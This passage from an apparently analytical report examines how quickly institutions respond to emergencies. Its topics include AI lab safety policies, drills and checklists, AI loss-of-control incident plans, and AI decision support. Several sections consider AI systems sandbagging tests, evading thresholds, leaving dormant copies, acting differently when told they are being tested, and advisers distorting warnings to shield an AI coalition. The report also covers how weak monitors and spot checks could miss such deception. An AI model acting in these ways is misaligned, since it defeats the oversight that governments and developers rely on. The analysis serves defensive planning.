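Anthropic and OpenAI acted without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so because it could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was safe enough for the lower level of protection. Acting when safety can't be shown reverses the default outcome, as the snapback did, and avoids the delay of arguing over ambiguous tests.

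Companies have also loosened some commitments:

- **Anthropic, May 2025.** Eight days before it applied its higher security standard for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.
- **OpenAI, April 2025.** A new version of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks that the framework tracks.
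- **Anthropic, February 2026.** The third version of its policy dropped the promise to hold back a model whenever the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

Google DeepMind's framework also says that some of its recommended protections would achieve much less unless the whole industry adopted them.

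These changes show that a trigger does little to bind an organisation that chooses the indicator, runs the test, certifies the result and can rewrite the rule. The aid agency in Bangladesh, by contrast, could not change the height of the river, which its trigger depended on. A reasonable argument for the changes is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous abilities from someone else a few months later. But the companies were already competing with rivals when they made the promises.

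### Triggers set by governments

Governments can make a trigger harder to rewrite by putting it in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then test the model for serious risks and reduce them. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply in the meantime.

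One advantage of computing power as an indicator is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, as the triggers set in Dow points did. The United States had a similar trigger for reporting, at 10^26 operations, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

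Some proposals would tie a halt to a model's abilities. In November 2024 Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in *Time*. Countries would agree now to stop the most dangerous training if government AI safety institutes judged that developers were close to losing control. Like Karnofsky's commitments, this would let governments sign without first agreeing on how near the danger is. They would still have to agree on what the institutes should measure, and the snapback suggests they would argue about the institutes themselves as soon as a judgment was unwelcome.

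A default that favours stopping might hold up better against that argument. For example, permission for a very large training run could lapse every 30 days unless a panel from several countries renewed it. A dispute within the panel would then stop the run. This would often interrupt harmless work, and if renewal required unanimity, one hostile government could hold up everyone else's research. A majority rule would reduce that risk. The treaty would also need inspectors already in place, or members could block enforcement as Russia and China did over Iran.

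A unified AI coalition would create a further problem because it could manipulate the indicator that activates the trigger. A river's level doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, but a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. The coalition could also spread its work so that no single system crossed a limit, or set off false alarms until people raised the threshold. Indicators that do not depend on a model's cooperation, such as electricity use or the number of chips in a building, would be harder to fake but would reveal less about what the models could do.

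## Whether plans and exercises shorten the response

A pre-agreed trigger can start a response without a new decision, but only if someone has worked out the response beforehand. Most institutions instead write and rehearse plans, then let whoever is in charge on the day decide whether to use them.

A written plan assigns responsibilities and resources for a kind of emergency. It could shorten the decision stage because leaders can pick from existing options. It could also shorten implementation because supplies and contracts are already in place. A playbook lists steps for the people carrying out the response, such as the checklist a surgical team follows when a patient's heart stops. It mostly helps with implementation. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond talk through an imagined scenario. That might also shorten acceptance, since a threat that officials have already discussed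 should seem less far-fetched when it arrives.

It is hard to tell from a tabletop exercise alone whether plans and exercises shorten the response. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) explains that tabletop exercises don't run in real time. Organisers compress the timeline so that participants can cover several parts of a crisis in a day. Drills and full-scale exercises usually do run in real time, but they cost more and need more staff.

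### Checklists and drills

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can stage the same emergency many times. In a trial published in 2013, 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with the checklists, but the trial mainly measured missed steps rather than speed.

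Few studies of plans and exercises have measured response times. *The impact of cognitive aids on resuscitation performance in in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Corazza, Fiorese and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 simulation studies and found that teams with paper or electronic aids performed better overall. Only three of the 14 studies on adult patients timed critical actions. One found no significant difference in the time to the first electric shock, another found that some times improved but others did not, and the third reported faster times without testing whether chance could explain them.

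A randomised trial that did measure time found that checklists sped up only one of ten actions. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 simulations at 22 Swedish primary care centres, using each centre's own equipment. Staff with checklists gave sugar or an equivalent drug to an unconscious diabetic patient after a median of 632 seconds, compared with 756 seconds for staff without them. With ten separate tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone, so even this two-minute gain is doubtful.

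A checklist can't fix most of what slowed the staff down. They used the adrenaline injector wrongly in 28 of 37 attempts, and some teams couldn't find the sugar solution. But the median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, after staff got feedback and a chance to practise with their equipment. The two scenarios differed, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

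Training has also coincided with faster treatment of real patients. Doctors can treat many strokes with a drug that dissolves the clot, and the sooner they give it, the more brain tissue they save. *Evaluating the effects of simulation training on stroke thrombolysis* (Aljuwaiser, Abdel-Fattah and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 studies of about 20,000 patients. After hospitals introduced simulation training, the time from a patient's arrival to the injection fell by an average of 15 minutes, with a likely range of 8 to 21. This is a large gain, since the usual target is under an hour. However, the studies compared the same hospitals before and after the training began, and several hospitals changed their stroke procedures at the same time.

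Stroke teams have two advantages over a government preparing for a new kind of threat. They practise for an emergency they will see again within days, and everyone agrees on what to do about it.

### Feeling prepared

Participants nearly always like exercises. In the Swedish trial, 90% said they would use the checklists in a real case, though the checklists had barely helped. After the national pandemic exercises described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in Mongolia and the Cook Islands thought they were better prepared for a future emergency.

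Training can raise confidence without a matching gain in speed. In *Effects of virtual reality-based disaster simulation education on nursing students*, students trained in virtual reality became more confident than a control group and more accurate at sorting casualties by urgency. They cut their sorting time by 19 seconds and the control group cut its time by 14.5 seconds, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

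Most research on disaster training lacks such a comparison. *Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 studies, of which 35 tested a single group before and after training and only 14 were randomised trials. Knowledge tests and participants' own ratings were the most common measures. *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy* reports a large average benefit across 18 controlled studies in educational outcomes, not in how fast anyone responded to a disaster.

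The evidence on tabletop exercises is even thinner. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies, one of them randomised. Ten recorded participants' reactions, but only two looked at what people did afterwards in their jobs.

One of those two is Skryabina and colleagues' study of the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people on 22 May 2017. Two months earlier, 108 health officials had held a tabletop exercise on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, health services tested the plan in real time against an imagined suicide bombing and gun attack. Staff who had taken part in either exercise felt better prepared on the night of the Arena bombing than those who had not, and said having practised the plan recently helped them coordinate.

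This evidence that exercises improved the response is closer to good testimony, although Skryabina and colleagues call it strong and objective. Only 86 people answered the survey, 79 of them about Manchester, and nobody timed the work of trained and untrained staff. A public inquiry into the bombing also found that a lesson from a 2016 exercise had not been learned. During that exercise, the police officer in charge became overloaded and failed to keep the other emergency services informed. The same thing happened on the night of the attack, and fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion.

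### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 tested the preparations of nearly every country at once. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5.

In early results, the index was a poor predictor of how countries fared. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, studied the 26 countries that had reported cases imported from China by 20 February 2020. The volume of travel from China explained most of the difference in how soon these countries found their first case, and preparedness scores explained little more. By July 2020, countries with higher scores had reported slightly more deaths per person, but the association was not significant after adjustment for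 the share of people over 65.

Later studies reversed the result on deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for under-reporting and age, and found fewer excess deaths in better-prepared countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that by the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths, but sub-Saharan Africa had reported only 9%. With reporting this uneven, two countries with the same true death rate could appear to differ more than eightfold.

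After both adjustments, countries with scores 10% higher had death rates about 16% lower in the first 100 days of their epidemics. By 300 days the difference was 10% and borderline statistically significant. The true death counts are estimates from a model, and a researcher who co-wrote both papers works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the original result to misclassified deaths, older populations, earlier outbreaks and overly simple analysis. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the correlation between scores and death rates in Britain and the main EU countries went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

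The corrected result still doesn't establish that planning saved lives, because rich countries with capable governments score well on most things. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that the link mostly disappeared within groups of similarly developed economies. Of the index's six categories, only early detection and the general "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, were clearly associated with fewer deaths in 2021. The response category, which includes emergency planning, added little. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that the index did not predict deaths in island countries, perhaps because islands could close their borders.

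### Two exercises before the pandemic

Britain and the United States had both rehearsed a pandemic shortly before COVID-19. About 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise in October 2016 based on a severe influenza outbreak. The report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It found, among other problems, that social care would have little capacity if hospitals had to discharge many patients.

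By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations. Officials had moved to other work, including preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. Few outsiders could press for action because the government did not publish the report until October 2020. Cygnus did save time on legislation, because it produced a draft emergency bill for an influenza pandemic that officials used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days.

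The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. The draft report was ready in October 2019, less than three months before the WHO learned of the cluster in Wuhan. In March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency management agency, while states competed with one another for masks.

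Both exercises found real weaknesses, but they could shorten a later response only if someone spent money and staff time fixing them. Both also assumed an influenza outbreak. Britain's plans assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading, which made it harder for officials to consider stopping the virus that arrived.

### Bank plans that regulators set aside

Leaders sometimes have a detailed plan ready but choose another option. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring large banks to prepare resolution plans, which describe how authorities could close or restructure a failing bank without a public rescue.

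Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, three months before it collapsed. When regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March 2023, they began with the normal procedure. Customers would get their insured deposits by Monday and the rest gradually, as regulators sold the bank's assets. More than 90% of the deposits were above the insurance limit. By Sunday, officials feared that uninsured depositors would flee other banks too, so they used a legal exception to protect all the bank's deposits.

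A week later Switzerland faced the failure of Credit Suisse, one of the world's about thirty most important banks. The Swiss regulator had a resolution plan ready, under which bondholders would have absorbed losses and become the bank's owners. Instead, the government arranged over a weekend for UBS, a rival, to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, with public guarantees. The finance minister argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators worldwide, later judged that the plan could have worked, but noted unresolved problems such as how American securities law would apply to the bonds.

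Neither choice was slow. The plans did not settle the decision because planners had focused on one failing bank, while leaders were worried about all the others. Officials with a plan for shutting down AI systems could face the same difficulty if hospitals and payment networks relied on those systems.

### Plans for an AI emergency

The most detailed plans for AI concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies had no common way to analyse such an event and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, so there was no agreed point at which the acceptance stage would end. The report recommends a shared definition, agreed warning signs, rules on whom to alert, and regular exercises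 at AI companies.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes what to do once people know they have a problem. It separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to oversee, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control.

| Severity | Accident | AI system resisting control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
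| 1 | emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2 | shutdowns across several countries | shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

An accident should stop once someone breaks the connections that sustain it, so automatic measures suit accidents well. But a hostile system would adapt and might leave dormant copies that restart when people restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore wants authorities to remove the threat before they lift any restrictions.

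He leaves out detection and verification, and argues that a response should work even if both go badly. That seems optimistic for the most severe measures, since leaders would want to be nearly certain before cutting a country's electricity. His proposal to make societies more resilient may be the better answer. With food stocks, backup power and protected medical supplies, a shutdown ordered on a false alarm would do less harm, so leaders could act on weaker evidence. Such preparations can therefore shorten acceptance as well as implementation.

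The London think tank Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch during one. Governments would settle the main obligations and wording early, keep the text modular so they could adapt it to events, and rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. They could postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. Its American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it.

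In that example, the draft saved time once governments agreed, but they took years to agree, and the amendment did not take effect until 2019. Chatham House accepts that using any draft would depend on political will at the time. The postponed questions are also the ones governments would be most likely to fight over in a crisis.

China has gone furthest in including AI in its general emergency planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines issued that September divide AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and describe what providers should do before, during and after an incident. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, because existing rules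 mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures.

Western governments rely more on reporting rules and on plans they wrote for other emergencies. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. In 2025, the EU also updated its plan for large cyberattacks. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents. Britain could use its emergency committee and the Civil Contingencies Act, a 2004 law that allows temporary emergency regulations. These arrangements could help officials learn of an incident and coordinate, but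 governments did not design them for an AI system that resists being switched off.

### What AI exercises can show

Governments and researchers have begun to rehearse AI crises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise on an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, covered an incident in the financial sector. The agency drew on both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

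In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies over several imagined years. Gruetzemacher and the game's other organisers reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. They reported that players often ended up racing each other, and that good outcomes nearly always required rivals to cooperate. Since the organisers wrote the rules and judged the results, other rules might have produced fewer races.

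Exercises like these can reveal a gap in a plan in a single session, for example if participants can't work out who has authority to disconnect a data centre. But testing a single group can't show that rehearsal makes people faster, because nobody knows how quickly the same people would have acted without rehearsing.

A better test would follow the design of the operating-room trial. Organisers could run each scenario in real time, give a playbook to a random half of the teams, and record when each team accepted that the threat was real and when it agreed on a response. If teams without a playbook took four hours on average and those with one took two, and times typically differed from the group's average by an hour and a half, about ten teams in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Some scenarios should be false alarms, because otherwise a team that shut everything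 down at the first warning would score best.

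## AI-drafted options and decision support for human institutions

Plans written before a crisis may not fit it, but AI tools can draft new options within minutes once it has begun. In decision support, AI tools gather information, make forecasts or draft options, and people make the decision. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from those tasks.

Suppose a government takes 30 days to decide on a response and spends two of them drafting options. A tool that drafted instantly would shorten the process by less than 7%. The table gives a hypothetical breakdown of the other 28 days, assuming that each step starts only after the previous one ends.

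| Step | Days | Saving if instant | What AI can do now | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 3 | 10% | search and summarise records | find out what no record contains |
| Forecasting | 1 | 3% | estimate probabilities | decide which outcomes matter |
| Drafting options | 2 | 7% | write many plans or texts | check them and choose |
| Consulting | 9 | 30% | group and summarise replies | read the proposal and respond |
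| Negotiating | 15 | 50% | suggest compromise wording | decide what they can accept |

Making the first three steps instant would save six days, while halving the negotiation would save seven and a half.

### Facts and forecasts

AI already saves days of fact-gathering when the facts are in digital records, as it did when Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in of July 2026. It has also caught up with skilled people at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

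Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, though professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that, on a separate test, AI models probably match people with exceptional forecasting records.

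Forecasting contests use questions with clear answers that arrive within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Leaders in a crisis often need to know what would happen under each of several options, but they see only the result of the one they choose. This makes it much harder to check whether an AI adviser is good at those forecasts.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that measured how fast AI can draft options. Developers built planning tools, and military staff worked on simulated problems with and without them. The plans specified, for instance, which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

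| Experiment | People | AI tools | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | not reported | about seven times as fast | AI made no more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | some AI plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | about 19 minutes | under a minute | 48% of human plans were usable, and 97% from the best AI tool |

The figures for the first two experiments come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In DASH-2 the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more positive and describes the software as about as accurate as people. It adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations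 from 70% to more than 90%. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results of DASH-3, which tested tools from seven teams. The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% is for typical human performance, so the comparison favours AI. Organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. Even so, Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one tool was faster than people and made fewer errors.

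Checking AI-drafted plans can use up much of the time saved. During DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If an officer needed three minutes to check a plan, checking ten would take half an hour, and checking 300 would take 15 hours. But an officer who wanted any workable plan could stop at the first valid one, which would take a little over four minutes on average if 70% of plans were valid.

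Suppose the officer's check always passes a good plan but catches only half of the bad ones. The chance that a plan which passes is still bad is

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The figure is about 1.5% for a tool whose plans are usable 97% of the time, and 35% for the human teams in DASH-3. A hurried check is therefore a reason to want a better tool, but not necessarily to prefer plans written by people.

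Drafting is a large share of the work when staff have to plan a strike within the hour, so saving 18 minutes with AI drafts matters. The same saving would make little difference to a cabinet decision that takes 30 days.

### Use in real operations

Armed forces have used AI in real operations, but outsiders know little about how much time it saved. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. The command had also tried a tool that proposed attack plans and weapons, but the tool often did worse than the staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's exact role is not public.

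In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

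If the officers are right, people still formally made the decisions but no longer checked them for mistakes. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

Even experts who have time to examine a case can follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 45% when the suggestion was wrong.

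### Writing laws and reading consultations

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan to use AI in lawmaking. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a system, announced on 14 April 2025, to draft new laws and revise old ones under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, according to Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws*, but the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* describes it as still in development. A government white paper, which Pinsent Masons summarise, now puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law".

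AI drafting alone could cut the time needed to make a law by 70% only if drafting took at least 70% of that time. That is more plausible in the Emirates, where the federal assembly is mostly advisory, than in the EU, where passing a law takes an average of 20 months after the Commission has finished its draft.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". But US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, accept public comments, often for 30 to 60 days, and answer the significant objections. A court can also strike down a badly drafted rule, which would waste far more time than the tool had saved.

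The Incubator for AI, a British government team, built a tool called Consult that finds the main themes in replies to public consultations and sorts each reply by theme. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, who belong to that team, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as Botox.

Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives the tool's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, as 0.76. The formula is

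F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the tool's labels that were right and R is the share of the right labels that it found. If P and R were equal, about a quarter of its labels were wrong and it missed about a quarter of those it should have used. People sorting replies also disagree with one another, and the errors had almost no effect on which themes ranked highest.

The median review took 23 seconds. At that rate, one official could check 2,000 replies in about 13 hours but would need 16 working weeks to check 100,000. The government therefore plans to use Consult on large consultations without officials reviewing every reply. That should be safe for counting common opinions, but less safe for finding a single reply that points out a fatal flaw, because missing it would not change the ranking.

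MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a similar pilot for local planning that Britain's housing ministry has supported. In both cases, AI shortens the analysis but not the weeks the public needs to read a proposal and reply.

### The Habermas Machine

Negotiation is the longest step in the 30-day example, and AI might shorten it by finding wording that everyone can accept. The best-known test is a 2024 Google DeepMind study of a program named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program works.

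Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 joint statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the program uses their criticisms to write revised statements for another vote.

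The study's experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain in the spring of 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group.

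The program wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. But discussing one question still took about 15 minutes, so people spent nearly all of that time reading, writing and ranking. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the time people take as the main limit on such tools and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That could remove the wait, but people who took no part in the argument might feel less bound by its result.

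Critics doubt that consensus is the right goal. The political theorist Volpe, as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, points out that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating a political problem as a technical one. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation well.

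The larger problem for decision speed is that the participants were members of the public with little at stake. Diplomats have instructions from their governments and can gain by hiding what they would accept. Tessler and colleagues note that people can exaggerate to exploit a mediator that weighs how strongly each person feels. Using rankings makes this harder but not impossible.

Suppose the 15 days of negotiation consist of five rounds, each with one day to write a new text and two for governments to consider it.

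| Use of AI | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Writes each text instantly | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Finds better texts, with no time saved on writing | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In this example, improving the drafts saves more time than producing them faster. A tool like this might have found the compromise on the EU's anti-piracy mission sooner, because there was a version Cyprus could accept. If governments' interests rule out any acceptable text, AI can only help them discover that earlier. The Habermas Machine experiments do not show whether AI would reduce the number of rounds of negotiation between governments.

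### Whether AI could speed up acceptance

AI could most easily shorten the time it takes to accept a warning where warnings get lost inside an organisation, as some did at the WHO during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. A tool that read every message from the field and forwarded the alarming ones to the Director-General might have saved weeks. It would have helped less before the invasion of Ukraine, when French officials had the intelligence but interpreted it differently.

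Leaders also have to trust the tool's advice. *AI as Strategist*, a mathematical model of advice in organisations, assumes that AI is strongest where there is plenty of data and least credible where a decision depends on judgement. If this is right, leaders would be least willing to trust AI about a new kind of threat, because there is little data on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and adopting decision-making tools before AI progress speeds up, and removing rules that make them needlessly hard for governments to use. Early adoption would give leaders time to learn when the tools are reliable. Trust can grow quickly with use. One officer in DASH-3 was sceptical at first but came to see the AI plans as a good starting point, although she thought some were only about 80% of a solution.

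However, an adviser's track record on rare threats builds up slowly. If 1% of weeks contain a real threat, the adviser faces only about one every two years. Leaders would have to judge the adviser mainly on how it handles smaller events, and handling those well doesn't guarantee handling rare threats well.

### Advice that leaves out options

AI can widen or narrow a group's choices. In a 2024 experiment with 293 writers, stories written with AI suggestions got better ratings than stories written without them, but they were also more similar to one another. If every ministry consults the same model, ministers may see many well-written options that all leave out the same considerations.

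In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games simulating crises. On each turn, the models chose from 30 actions, eight of which were concessions ranging from a token gesture to complete surrender. In 329 turns, no model chose a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was returning to the starting position.

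At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to become much more dangerous under time limits. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But a government would be most tempted to rely on AI advice under a deadline, so tests without one could be badly misleading.

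The results are less alarming in other ways. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because a rule of the game randomly made some actions more extreme. The game also had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

Why the models escalate is unclear. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that the training texts are the cause, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. They also argue that such games provide evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

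League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that escalation comes from the goals the models are given. In their own game, two AI-run countries with nuclear weapons found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side received extra weapons. The countries used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

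If they are right, the wording of a request could change the advice. A minister who asked how to win might get more dangerous options than one who asked how to end the crisis.

It is also hard to tell from a test how a model will advise in a real crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war in 32 scenarios. Half the time, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing.

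The models' apparent priorities changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, but when the sentence was included, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive. Still, an official who had seen only the announced test would have expected a more cautious adviser than the government got.

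### When the adviser might side with the threat

A government facing a unified AI coalition might be taking advice from members of that coalition. Such an adviser could delay the government's response by calling a real warning a probable false alarm or by recommending another week of study. Either would sound reasonable because most warnings are false.

One remedy is to consult several independent models. Suppose each of three advisers has a 10% chance of serving the coalition. If those chances are independent, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two serve it and can outvote the third. If all three are copies of one model, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single adviser. For models from different companies, the chance is probably in between, because developers use much of the same training data and sometimes train one model on another's answers.

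Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed another approach in 2023. An older, weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, rates how suspicious each of the stronger model's outputs looks, and people review the most suspicious ones. This makes good use of limited human time, but the weaker model may miss a deception it is not capable enough to understand.

Staff can also make spot checks, but random ones are likely to catch only frequent dishonesty. If an AI adviser distorts 50 of 1,000 reports and staff check 50 at random, there is about a 93% chance that they check at least one of the distorted ones. If it distorts only the report that matters most, the chance is 5%. Staff should always check the few claims on which the decision depends, for example by calling the laboratory that reported a result or looking at the original photograph. They can do that quickly only if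 the government has kept sources that do not pass through the AI system.

Governments could also let any single adviser trigger a minor, reversible step, such as pausing a test, so that a dishonest majority could not suppress a warning. This would produce more false alarms. If three honest advisers each independently raised a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, at least one would do so in about 14% of those weeks. The government would have to choose a step it could tolerate taking about seven times a year.
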